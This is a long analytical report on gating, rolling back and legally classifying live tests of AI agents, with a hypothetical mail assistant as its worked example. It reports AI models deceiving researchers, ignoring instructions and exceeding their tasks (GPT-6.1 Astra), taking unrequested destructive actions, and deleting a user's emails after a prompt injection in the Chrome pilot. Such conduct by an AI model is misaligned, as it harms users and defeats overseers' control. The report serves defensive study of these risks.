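The number of failures allowed is lower than the number expected at the maximum acceptable rate, because an assistant that fails too often could still have few failures in one week by chance. At exactly 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, the shadow run would produce 14 failures on average, with only about a 3% chance of 7 or fewer. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

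Because the pass mark is this cautious, an assistant that fails at half the allowed rate would still have about a 40% chance of missing it in the shadow run. The four-state scheme therefore separates an inconclusive result from a rejection. After ten failures, the developer could run more shadow tasks if the plan allowed for this from the start. Extending the run whenever the result was disappointing would give a bad assistant extra chances to pass.

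Like the estimates from the controlled test, these calculations assume that failures are independent and that someone notices each one. Because failures may not be independent, the developer should also count the mailboxes affected. In the shadow run, volunteers can mark each proposed deletion as right or wrong. In the preview, the developer could ask volunteers to check a random sample from the holding folder to estimate how many mistakes they had missed.

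The limits become stricter as more people are exposed. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* similarly recommends starting with thresholds close to an agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves. It warns that loose thresholds let bad versions through and very tight ones block legitimate changes.

The assistant also needs a gate for prompt injection. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. During the shadow run, the developer could plant 300 hostile emails and require that none of them lead to a harmful proposal. If none did, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 1%. Real attackers would invent new attacks, though, so the developer should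 not enable the send tool based on this result alone.

The test should stop the first time the assistant sends a message, permanently deletes one or exceeds its cap, because any of these events means that a control the developer relied on has failed. A single such event would look negligible if it were averaged over 280,000 tasks.

For ordinary mistakes, the developer needs a stop rule that accounts for daily checks of the results. At the preview's limit, the agent would make about two wrongful deletions a day. Five or more would occur by chance on about 5% of days, so a 14-day preview would have a 53% chance of at least one such day. Stopping only at eight or more in a day would reduce the chance of a false alarm over the whole preview to about 1.5%. A lower threshold is safer for the volunteers, but staff may start to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

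If developers add a send tool after the assistant has passed every gate without one, they should treat the new version as a new candidate and begin again with a shadow run. The earlier results are not evidence that the assistant can send messages safely.

### What a rollback can and cannot restore

When a version fails, developers usually roll back to an earlier one. AWS recommends returning to a version that the team has marked as reliable, because the most recent earlier version may be only an hour old and equally faulty. It sets a target of under five minutes for a rollback and advises teams to rehearse every quarter. AWS notes elsewhere that teams that don't rehearse may discover missing permissions, or versions that no longer work together, during their first real rollback.

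OpenAI has a faster way to stop work in research, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Volunteers give the mail assistant about 830 tasks an hour, so it would begin about 8 more tasks in 35 seconds and about 70 in five minutes, on top of those it ran before anyone noticed the fault.

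Neither method can recall an email the assistant has already sent, because a copy is on the recipient's mail server, which neither the volunteer nor the developer controls.

The developer must then consider compensating actions, which are new actions that reduce the effects of earlier ones. Some are simple, such as the volunteer moving letters back from the holding folder or subscribing to a newsletter again. If the assistant has told the accountant to stop writing, the volunteer can explain the mistake, but the accountant may already have missed a deadline while waiting for instructions. If it has sent a medical letter to the wrong person, asking that person to delete it may prompt them to read it. A person should decide what to do in cases like these, since the faulty agent could make things worse.

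A rollback also needs to cover the agent's memory. The new version may have wrongly saved a note that mail from the accountant's address is a newsletter. If the rollback restores the old instructions but leaves the note, the old version could repeat the mistake. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore includes memory in its recovery plan. It also advises developers to identify irreversible actions before enabling them.

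A delay like the one Railway applied to deletions could also make sending messages temporarily reversible. If the software held each outgoing message for ten minutes, a rollback could cancel every message still in the queue. This would help most when a faulty update causes a sudden surge of messages, and less with a single strange email, which people might not notice for days.

### What happens when reviewers are overloaded

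Human review, whether at gates or of individual actions between them, can fail if there is too much of it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams who receive too many low-risk cases may bypass the review or "approve mechanically". Anthropic similarly found that testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones. AWS says that people also bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies.

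*VeriWeave Govern* also shows how a cautious system can create this workload. Its software can allow an action, deny it or send it to a human reviewer, which it does with anything unfamiliar. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested it on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people independently judged that 80 of the actions could go ahead, but the software sent 30 of them to a reviewer. It did not allow anything that the two people would have stopped.

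If each of the mail assistant's 20,000 daily tasks included one harmless action, and the software sent the same share of these to reviewers as it did in the invented cases, reviewers would receive 7,500 unnecessary requests a day. At two minutes each, these would take 250 hours. The invented cases were probably harder than ordinary mail tasks, so the real number could be much lower, but even a tenth as many requests would occupy about three full-time reviewers.

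A language model could filter the requests more accurately than the rule-based software. On the same 150 cases, Gemma 4 31B agreed with the two people 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the software, and neither allowed anything the two people would have stopped. But attackers can manipulate a model. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a language model to classify risk if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because a hostile email could cause it to classify a dangerous request as harmless. A developer could use a model to advise reviewers and keep fixed rules for deleting and sending.

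Developers can also ask for fewer approvals. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* puts a "notify" tier between letting an agent act freely and making it ask first. Moving newsletters to the holding folder would fit that tier, because the volunteer can undo the move after being notified.

For the remaining requests, AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences along with the proposed action, and blocking the action if nobody answers in time. A volunteer would find "Delete 48 messages?" nearly impossible to judge on its own, but could spot the accountant in a list of senders. The developer could also check that reviewers are paying attention by adding 20 obviously wrong requests a week to a safe copy of the queue, and pause the test if they approved more than two.

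### The Windows and Chrome previews

Microsoft has used several of these limits in a preview of agents for Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a setting that lets an agent such as Copilot Actions work with a user's apps and files in the background. In November 2025, Microsoft began gradually releasing the setting to Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The page's last dated update, on 5 December 2025, still describes the setting as a preview.

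The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Each agent then works in its own account, which makes it easier to restrict the agent and to tell its actions from the user's. Within the user's personal directory, it can ask for access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft warns that hostile text in a document or on screen could override the agent's instructions, leading it to leak data or install malware.

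These limits are useful, but an agent could still do a lot of damage, since many people keep nearly everything they value in those six folders. The agent can also open any folder that all users of the computer share. At first, enabling the setting gave agents read and write access to the six folders, and users could limit that access only by turning the whole setting off. The December update added separate permissions for each agent, which can be set to "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow".

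"Allow Always" is convenient but much broader than the standing permissions AWS recommends, which cover a specific command or resource and which the user can withdraw. A user who wants help sorting a folder of holiday photos may end up letting the agent edit tax records in another folder.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot of a Chrome extension was more like the mail assistant's preview. It began in August with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before Anthropic added the safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

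About one in nine known attacks still worked, so a rule requiring fewer than 1% to succeed would have stopped this pilot. Anthropic instead limited the number of testers, blocked some risky categories of website, and had Claude ask before actions such as purchases. There is a good argument for this approach, since lab tests cannot reproduce every attack found on the web. But at that success rate, a small preview protects the public mainly by limiting the risk to the testers.

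### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers have strong commercial reasons to approve a nearly finished product for release, so it is informative when one holds a product back. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October.

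*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the model. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. It was also expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. That combination would be particularly dangerous in an agent, because a more independent model can do more before anyone notices that it has exceeded its task.

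This is good evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a release, but weaker evidence that it stops the right releases. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after its own tests had shown more unrequested destructive actions than before, and "the bar" is not a number that outsiders could use to compare the two decisions. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and having a strong new model already on sale probably made it easier to hold back the next one.

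OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. For staff use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For outside use, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The separate safeguards for staff use are the most relevant to other developers, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone decides whether to sell it.

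OpenAI has also used gates to decide when to restart work. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The mail assistant's test plan should likewise specify what the developer must fix before restarting, because pressure to resume begins as soon as a test stops.

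### Is every change a production change?

For ordinary production software, engineers use change control, which means they record, test and approve each change and prepare a way to reverse it. The argument for doing the same in a live agent test is that the accounts are real and small edits can change what the agent does to them.

AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* gives the example of an IT support agent that can reset passwords. An edit to its prompt accidentally removes the instruction to pass unresolved problems to a person. Later, a model upgrade changes how the agent interprets "escalate". Neither change touches the program's code, so a review limited to code would miss both. For this reason, AWS lists treating prompt changes as low-risk among the common mistakes.

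The opposing argument is that developers run a preview to learn, and they cannot learn much if every correction takes weeks. In the four-state scheme's worked example, the first update needs about 85,000 graded observations for each measure, and the hundredth needs about 232,000, because the scheme requires stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows. About 68,000 of the first 85,000 have to be compared with a trusted reference, which would take people more than 2,200 hours at two minutes each. The formula is deliberately conservative, but even a version that required much less work would be too slow for a two-week preview.

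Slow review can also make a test more dangerous. If the mail assistant is filing the accountant's letters as newsletters, volunteers remain at risk until the fix is released. Changes that only reduce the assistant's powers, such as switching off deletion, should therefore take effect immediately and go to reviewers afterwards.

The two arguments are compatible if change control does not always require full human review. Every change could get a version number, automated tests and a rehearsed rollback procedure, while only the riskier changes wait for human review. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends running automated tests on every change to code or configuration. These tests may take minutes rather than weeks.

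Recognising a risky change is the hard part. AWS places minor wording changes in its lowest tier if they "can't materially alter agent behavior". But an engineer may not know before testing whether a change meets that condition, and the one who wrote it is likely to be optimistic.

A better method, which Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest, is to run old cases through a new set of rules and list which decisions change. The developer of the mail assistant could do the same with the 14,000 tasks from the shadow run. A new prompt that changes only the style of summaries can go ahead after the automated checks, but a person should look at any deletions the assistant proposes only under the new prompt. Models vary from run to run, so the developer would first have to measure how often the assistant makes different decisions on the same task under the old prompt.

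Developers should compare each update's failure rate with that of a fixed earlier version as well as the most recent one. If each update is allowed to raise the failure rate by up to 10%, ten updates can multiply it by about 2.6 without breaking the rule.

Unlike wording changes, new tools and permissions should go through full review every time, because they increase the possible damage even if the agent never uses them in a replay. A developer could reasonably make dozens of wording changes during a two-week preview, but would rarely have a good reason to add a send tool partway through.

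### What testers can judge for themselves

Developers often justify a risky preview by pointing out that testers chose to join and read a warning. This argument has some merit, since volunteers may enjoy early access and accept mistakes that would annoy ordinary customers, and a developer that discloses the preview's weaknesses treats testers more fairly than one that hides them.

Testers can rarely judge from a warning how likely the harm is. A Windows user can understand that a malicious document might lead an agent to leak files, but not whether this is likely to happen once a month or once in a hundred years. Anthropic's figure of 11.2% is more informative, but it is the chance that an attack succeeds, and testers do not know how often they will be attacked. Even the developer, with test results, logs and engineers, may be unable to estimate the risk, so it is unreasonable to expect a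 volunteer to do better after reading a web page.

Someone else may also make the choice for the people affected. When an administrator enables the Windows setting, it applies to everyone who uses the computer. A parent could turn it on for a family computer without the other members reading the warning, although later permission requests give them some control. People who write to the mail assistant's volunteers are given no choice.

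Preview testers may have less protection than later customers. Microsoft says it will add more detailed security and privacy controls during the preview, before general release, so the first testers use the agent when its controls are least complete. A developer can compensate by giving early versions fewer powers, as Microsoft partly does by limiting the agent's access to folders.

Opting in is a good reason to expose volunteers to small, visible mistakes that they can reverse, such as a newsletter in the wrong folder, but not to permanent loss or to attacks whose frequency nobody can estimate. For those risks, the developer should keep the tool switched off until the evidence meets the gate's criteria, even if many volunteers are willing to accept the risk.

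## When do EU product rules treat a test as a release?

Most duties under EU product rules begin when a product is first supplied, and a developer can supply a product while still calling it a test. Public previews and staff use often raise this problem, while controlled tests rarely do because nobody outside the project receives anything. There is a good argument that either a public preview or staff use can start duties under the AI Act, but it depends on how one reads the Act.

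### Three events that start legal duties

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how the Act's definitions of supply apply to systems that developers use internally. The same definitions apply to previews.

| Event | Definition in the AI Act | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Commercial supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU, paid or free | A volunteer in the EU gets access to the mail assistant |
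| Placing on the market | The first making available | The first such volunteer gets access |
| Putting into service | Supply for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for the system's intended purpose | The developer's EU staff start using the assistant for their own mail |

The Act covers providers wherever they are based, so a US developer that offers a preview to people in the EU has to consider all three.

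The Act's definition of making available includes supply "free of charge", so giving a preview away does not exempt it. The supply must still be part of a commercial activity, which the European Commission (2022) describes in its Blue Guide, a handbook to EU product law, as providing goods in a business-related context. The Guide says authorities should decide case by case, considering the regularity of the supplies, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. A loan or a gift can be enough. The Guide is not binding, but the authorities that enforce product rules rely on it heavily, according to *The new blue* (2022), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

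The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Under the Act, supplying a free product may count as commercial if users must provide personal data to use it, unless the supplier needs the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A free mail preview could count as commercial if the developer also studied volunteers' messages to decide which features to sell.

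The best argument that a preview is not on the market is that the product does not exist yet. Under the Blue Guide, supplying a product counts as a release only after the manufacturing stage, and handing over pre-production units for testing or validation does not count while manufacture continues. This rule works well for physical goods. For example, a company that lends ten prototype headsets to a laboratory has clearly not begun selling headsets.

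The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), says that sharing unfinished code for testing or review during design and development does not place it on the market. In the final version, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is placed on the market once its manufacture is complete and someone first supplies it commercially. Neither the draft nor the summary gives a test for when manufacture is complete. Software has no production line to mark that point, and the developer of the mail assistant might keep changing its instructions every week for years.

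The Blue Guide's factors suggest that twenty testers who work through a list of tasks and report faults are part of development. A preview that the developer advertises, includes in a paid subscription and encourages people to use for their daily work looks much more like a supplied product, even if the developer is still fixing it. The developer's word alone should not decide when manufacture ends, because a company could then postpone its duties indefinitely by calling its product unfinished.

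### What Article 2(8) excludes

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a system is on the market or in service. Developers must still follow other EU law during that work. Testing in real-world conditions "shall not be covered by that exclusion". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this wording unchanged.

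A controlled test of the mail assistant on invented data or a replay of copied mail therefore falls outside the AI Act, although data protection law still applies to the copies. The exclusion does not apply to the preview with 1,000 volunteers, because the assistant works in real mailboxes.

A shadow run is harder to classify. The Act describes real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. In a shadow run, the assistant reads real, current mail, but the software blocks its actions. A developer could argue that blocking the actions makes the environment a simulation. The argument that it is real-world testing seems slightly stronger, since the mailbox and its contents are real, but the Act does not mention shadow runs.

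Losing the exclusion does not by itself create duties. The Act applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, and a real-world test counts as neither if it meets certain conditions. Outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes, those conditions are in Articles 60, 60a and 61 and are for high-risk systems. The developer of an unreleased CV sorter can therefore follow a set procedure for a live test, but the developer of the mail assistant has no equivalent because its product is not high-risk.

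Lawyers could read this gap in two ways. On the lenient reading, the EU saw no need to regulate live tests of low-risk systems, so the developer may test freely until it finishes the product. On the strict reading, a live test counts as a release unless it meets the Act's conditions for an exception. A developer whose test cannot meet them has to apply the ordinary definitions, under which a free public preview may be a product on the market.

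The strict reading is more convincing for a preview that anyone can join, and the lenient one for a small, closed test, where the argument about unfinished manufacture is stronger. The mail assistant's preview falls somewhere between them. Anthropic's Chrome pilot also had 1,000 testers, but they were paying subscribers, so a similar pilot in the EU would have a fairly clear commercial context. These are interpretations, and a court could decide differently.

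Whether the test counts as a release would matter little for the mail assistant under the AI Act itself, because few duties apply to a system that is not high-risk. These mainly concern transparency, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. It would matter more if the developer's advertising made the assistant high-risk, because a preview on the market would then need to meet the full set of high-risk requirements once they apply.

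Under Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes, a provider that puts its own general-purpose model into its own system also places the model on the market when it makes that system available or puts it into service. A developer that built its own model could therefore also owe the separate duties for general-purpose models from the first day of a preview, whatever the assistant's risk class. A developer that licenses a model from another company would not take on those duties merely by running the preview.

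### The Cyber Resilience Act's rule for betas

Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act has a rule for unfinished software, but the rule applies only to products covered by that Act, and many agents are not. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's final guidance treats apps and browser extensions that run on the user's device as covered, but generally not web applications used only through a browser. The mail assistant would probably fall outside the Act if volunteers used it on a website. If they installed it as a phone app, the Act would cover the app and any remote processing by the developer that the app needs to work.

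Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, so developers do not need an exemption from its main requirements before then. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Products already on the market when the main requirements begin are not subject to them unless the developer substantially modifies the product, but agents change so often that few are likely to remain outside the requirements for long.

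Article 4(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act stops EU countries from blocking unfinished software that does not comply with the Act, on three conditions. The developer may offer the software only for the limited period that testing requires, and must display a visible sign that it does not comply and will be available only for testing. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of unfinished software.

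Recital 37 adds that developers should assess the risks before release, meet the security requirements and handle vulnerabilities as far as possible, and not force users to upgrade to a test version. The exemption does not cover safety components under other EU product laws, as Prighter's *Article 4 Free movement* shows.

The table applies these conditions to an installed version of the mail assistant that does not yet meet the security requirements.

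| Condition | 14-day preview | Open-ended beta | Canary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited period required for testing | Yes | Doubtful without a test plan and an end date | Yes, if the trial has a deadline |
| Visible sign of non-compliance | Only if the developer adds one | The word "beta" is probably not enough | No, if users notice nothing |
| Available only for testing | Yes, if access ends with the test | Doubtful if customers use it for everyday work | Doubtful, because the users are ordinary customers |
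| No forced upgrade | Yes, because volunteers chose to join | Yes, if a finished version remains available | No, if the developer switches users automatically |

A canary release fits the exemption badly because its usual advantage is that users carry on as normal, which conflicts with the visible sign. A developer can avoid the problem by making the canary version comply fully, so that it needs no exemption.

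The Act sets no maximum length for a beta, which is sensible because some faults take a long time to find. By the rule of three, the mail assistant would need about 300,000 clean tasks to show that it wrongfully deletes something in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, which would take 15 days at 20,000 tasks a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million clean tasks, or 150 days. A developer with a plan like this could reasonably defend a five-month beta.

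A beta with no end date and no stated question for the test to answer would be much harder to defend. A developer can always say that it is still gathering feedback, since companies do this even with finished products. If that were enough, the words "limited period" would have no effect. An open-ended beta that people pay for and depend on probably does not qualify, although the Act does not state this explicitly.

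Adding a preview feature to a finished app may count as a substantial modification. The Act's recitals treat a feature update as one if it changes the product's original functions and increases the security risk in ways the manufacturer did not foresee, and they say that adding features typically gives attackers more ways in. Adding a send tool to a mail app that could previously only search would be a strong candidate. Orrick also reports that the final guidance treats variants with different enabled functions as distinct products. A developer that switches on an agent for 1% of its users may therefore have created a second product, and would have to decide whether that product complies or qualifies as a test version.

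Article 4(3) also helps in interpreting the AI Act. It refers to developers making unfinished software available on the market, and allows this under certain conditions. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if releasing a beta to outside users never counted as making it available. The AI Act defines "making available" in nearly identical terms but has no exemption for betas, which supports the strict reading that a public preview counts as making a system available.

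The argument is only suggestive, because the two laws deal with different risks. The European Commission states in its draft that the guidance does not apply to other EU laws, and it may later publish guidance on the overlap with the AI Act. It is also slightly unclear whether the current guidance has been formally adopted. Orrick says the Commission adopted it on 27 July 2026, but *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, says the Commission approved the text and will formally adopt it once all translations are ready.

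### Is staff use a deployment?

OpenAI's employees had access to GPT-4 for six months before its public release, according to Pistillo. Unlike California's law on frontier models, the AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies the risks of internal use, argues that the Act covers much of it but says the question remains open.

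The most direct argument for treating internal use as a release relies on the AI Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supply "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its EU staff an agent for their work is supplying a system for its own use. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users, and its scope contains no general exception for internal use.

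Pistillo offers three more arguments:

- A company that gives its staff a system for business purposes might be placing it on the market, because the Blue Guide defines commercial activity so broadly.
- A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, apart from personal use, so a developer whose EU staff use its agent could be a deployer as well as a provider.
- The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. If an agent in California writes a report and a colleague in Dublin relies on it, the Act may apply.

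The argument about placing on the market is the weakest. Most people would not say that a company puts a tool on the market by giving it to employees, and Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would remove most of the difference between the two events. The Blue Guide says that making a product for one's own use is not placing it on the market, but Cooley found that one of the guide's examples suggests that a manufacturer does place a product on the market when it supplies its own employees.

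The Blue Guide recognises that some product laws cover own use. The AI Act does so in its definition, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not. The European Commission's FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act say that development tools a manufacturer builds for its own use are outside the Act unless the manufacturer also sells them separately. A staff trial could therefore trigger duties under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

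#### The research exceptions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models only if a developer "specifically developed" them for scientific research and put them into service for that "sole purpose". A developer might claim this exception for an agent that its staff use only for research, but Pistillo argues that "specifically" and "sole" make the exception narrow, and that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. A model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw, to study that flaw in a laboratory, would probably qualify, but the mail assistant would not, because its developer built it to become a product.

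The boundary is less clear for agents that help with AI research. Pistillo draws an analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH distinguishes scientific research, which is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from product-oriented research, which can take place in a pilot plant. By analogy, the scale and purpose of AI research would help determine whether it is scientific. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect guide, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose is also an imperfect guide, because a discovery from basic research can soon end up in a product.

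The other objection is that staff use may count as testing before release, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. Pistillo answers that the exclusion covers research and testing only until a system first goes into service, whether inside or outside the company. On this view, the Act applies from then on, except to systems built and used solely for scientific research, which stay outside it throughout.

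This reconciliation makes sense of the text, but it requires someone to identify when testing becomes use. An engineer who spends an afternoon trying to make the mail assistant delete the wrong messages is only testing it, but fifty employees who let it handle their real mail for ten days are also using it. The last sentence of Article 2(8), which Pistillo does not discuss, strengthens the case for covering the employees' trial, because even if the trial is a test, it takes place in real-world conditions and the exclusion does not apply.

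The developer's best reply is that a system is put into service only if it is used for its intended purpose. If the developer's documents describe the assistant as a consumer product, the developer could argue that staff use on company mail falls outside that purpose. Pistillo suggests that internal use becomes an intended purpose if the provider intends it. But the Act bases that purpose on instructions, marketing and technical documents, and an unfinished internal tool may have hardly any. It would be odd if a developer could avoid the Act by writing less down, so a court might well agree with Pistillo.

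Whether internal use counts as putting into service matters most when a developer uses a high-risk system on people outside the company. Suppose a company's own recruiters use its unreleased CV sorter to choose whom to interview. Nobody outside the company has bought or downloaded the sorter, but real applicants may miss out on a job because of its ranking. If internal use did not count, those applicants would have less protection under the Act than people applying for jobs at the company's first customer.

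#### General-purpose models used internally

General-purpose models need a separate analysis because the Act covers them when a provider places them on the market and does not mention putting them into service. Its definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry. A developer could therefore argue that a model it has never released is exempt.

Pistillo points out that staff usually use a model through an agent or another system built around it. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market once that system goes into service. Pistillo also cites the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

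Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. This exception would probably cover a model that drafts the canteen menu, but probably not staff use of the mail assistant, because employees' mailboxes contain other people's messages. It might also exclude a coding model that writes much of a company's product, since the company could hardly provide the product without it.

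### Product liability for previews

The new Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay when a product causes harm. It covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries apply it through their own laws. The European Commission describes the liability as strict, which means an injured person has to show a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

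The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Its liability rules could therefore cover the web version of the mail assistant even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not. Source code on its own is not a product under the Directive, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidance, but national law may still make the code's author liable.

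The Directive has no exemption for betas. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the dispute over whether a preview counts as a release would also arise in a claim for damages. The developer would have to prove that it had not yet supplied the product commercially, even though 1,000 people were using it. That would be difficult if it had advertised the preview or charged for it.

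A preview label may still affect whether the product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider how the developer presented it. People can reasonably expect more mistakes from a test version. But according to the Directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. A notice that "this preview may delete your mail" would probably not protect a developer that released the assistant without any limit on deletions.

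The rules also cover updates during the preview. The European Commission says a manufacturer remains liable for defects it introduces through an update after the product reaches the market. If a faulty version released on the fifth day emptied volunteers' mailboxes, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the first day's version had worked.

For mail agents, the Directive's limits on the damage it covers matter more than the preview label. It covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not data used for professional purposes. A volunteer who lost family letters could have a claim, but a company such as PocketOS could not claim under the Directive for its booking records. If the victim can recover the data at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate, so the volunteer in the newsletter example might receive nothing if the accountant sent the letters again. The accountant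 could not claim under the Directive for the unpaid time spent resending them, because it compensates individuals only for injury, damaged property and lost private data.

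## What conditions does the EU AI Act set for real-world testing?

The EU AI Act lets developers test high-risk systems on real people before release. A test does not count as a release if it meets conditions that include official approval, informed consent, a time limit and a way to reverse the system's decisions. The last condition is hard for agents to meet, because nobody can recall an email once an agent has sent it.

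### What the developer gains

Under the Act's definition of real-world testing, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the developer must aim to collect reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it also meets all the conditions in Article 57, which covers tests in regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, which covers tests outside them.

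A developer must meet all 11 conditions in Article 60(4) to keep this protection. Article 60 does not permit tests of banned practices, and it does not replace any ethical review that other laws require.

Suppose the developer of the CV sorter turns it into an agent that ranks applications, emails applicants about missing documents, contacts their referees and sends rejections. The developer wants to test it with an employer that expects 2,000 applications for 40 jobs over three months. The agent is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants, so the developer can test it under Article 60.

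### Approval, registration and time limits

The developer must first send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will take place. The plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, dates and monitoring. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved in countries whose law recognises approval by silence. This rule prevents a slow authority from blocking tests indefinitely, but it could also let a test on real applicants begin before any official has read the plan.

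The developer must also register the test in an EU database, which gives it an identification number. Most tests of systems for policing, migration and border control go in a section the public cannot see. A developer based outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU. Test data may leave the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires.

The test may last only as long as its aims require, and no more than six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. Article 60 does not require the authority to approve the extension.

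### Informed consent

Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires the developer to get each participant's consent before the test. Applicants must first receive clear information about:

- the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause
- how the test will work and how long they will take part
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage
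- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions
- the test's identification number and whom to contact

The developer must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. This consent is separate from any consent that data protection law requires.

Job applicants may not feel free to refuse, because they want to please the employer. If 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants agree and the recruiters handle the other 600 themselves, the recruiters will know who refused. The employer could avoid this by randomly assigning 700 of the 1,400 to the recruiters as well. The recruiters would then have 1,300 applications without knowing which applicants had refused, and the developer would have a group to compare with the agent's 700.

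Applicants who withdraw from the test can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawing does not undo what the agent has already done. The employer should store test records separately from applications, so that people who withdraw can still be considered for the job.

Article 60 also requires appropriate protection for participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but does not specify what that involves. For this agent, it could mean having a recruiter handle any application that mentions a disability, since the agent might misinterpret a long break from work due to medical treatment.

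The only exception to informed consent is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

### Oversight, incidents and liability

Both the developer and the employer must have qualified people with enough time, training and authority to oversee the test. A junior recruiter who notices bad rejections but has no power to stop them would not qualify. The developer must also give the employer instructions and the information it needs to decide whether to take part, and the two must agree in writing who is responsible for what.

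The developer must report serious incidents to the authority and immediately reduce the harm. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for quickly recalling the system. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory rejections could qualify.

Article 60 makes the developer liable for damage under existing EU and national liability law. A rejected job applicant would mostly rely on national law, because the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity.

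### Who can refuse or stop a test

The authority can reject the plan, demand information and carry out unannounced inspections. Under Article 76, it can also suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions. Each applicant can refuse to take part or leave the test, but cannot stop it for others.

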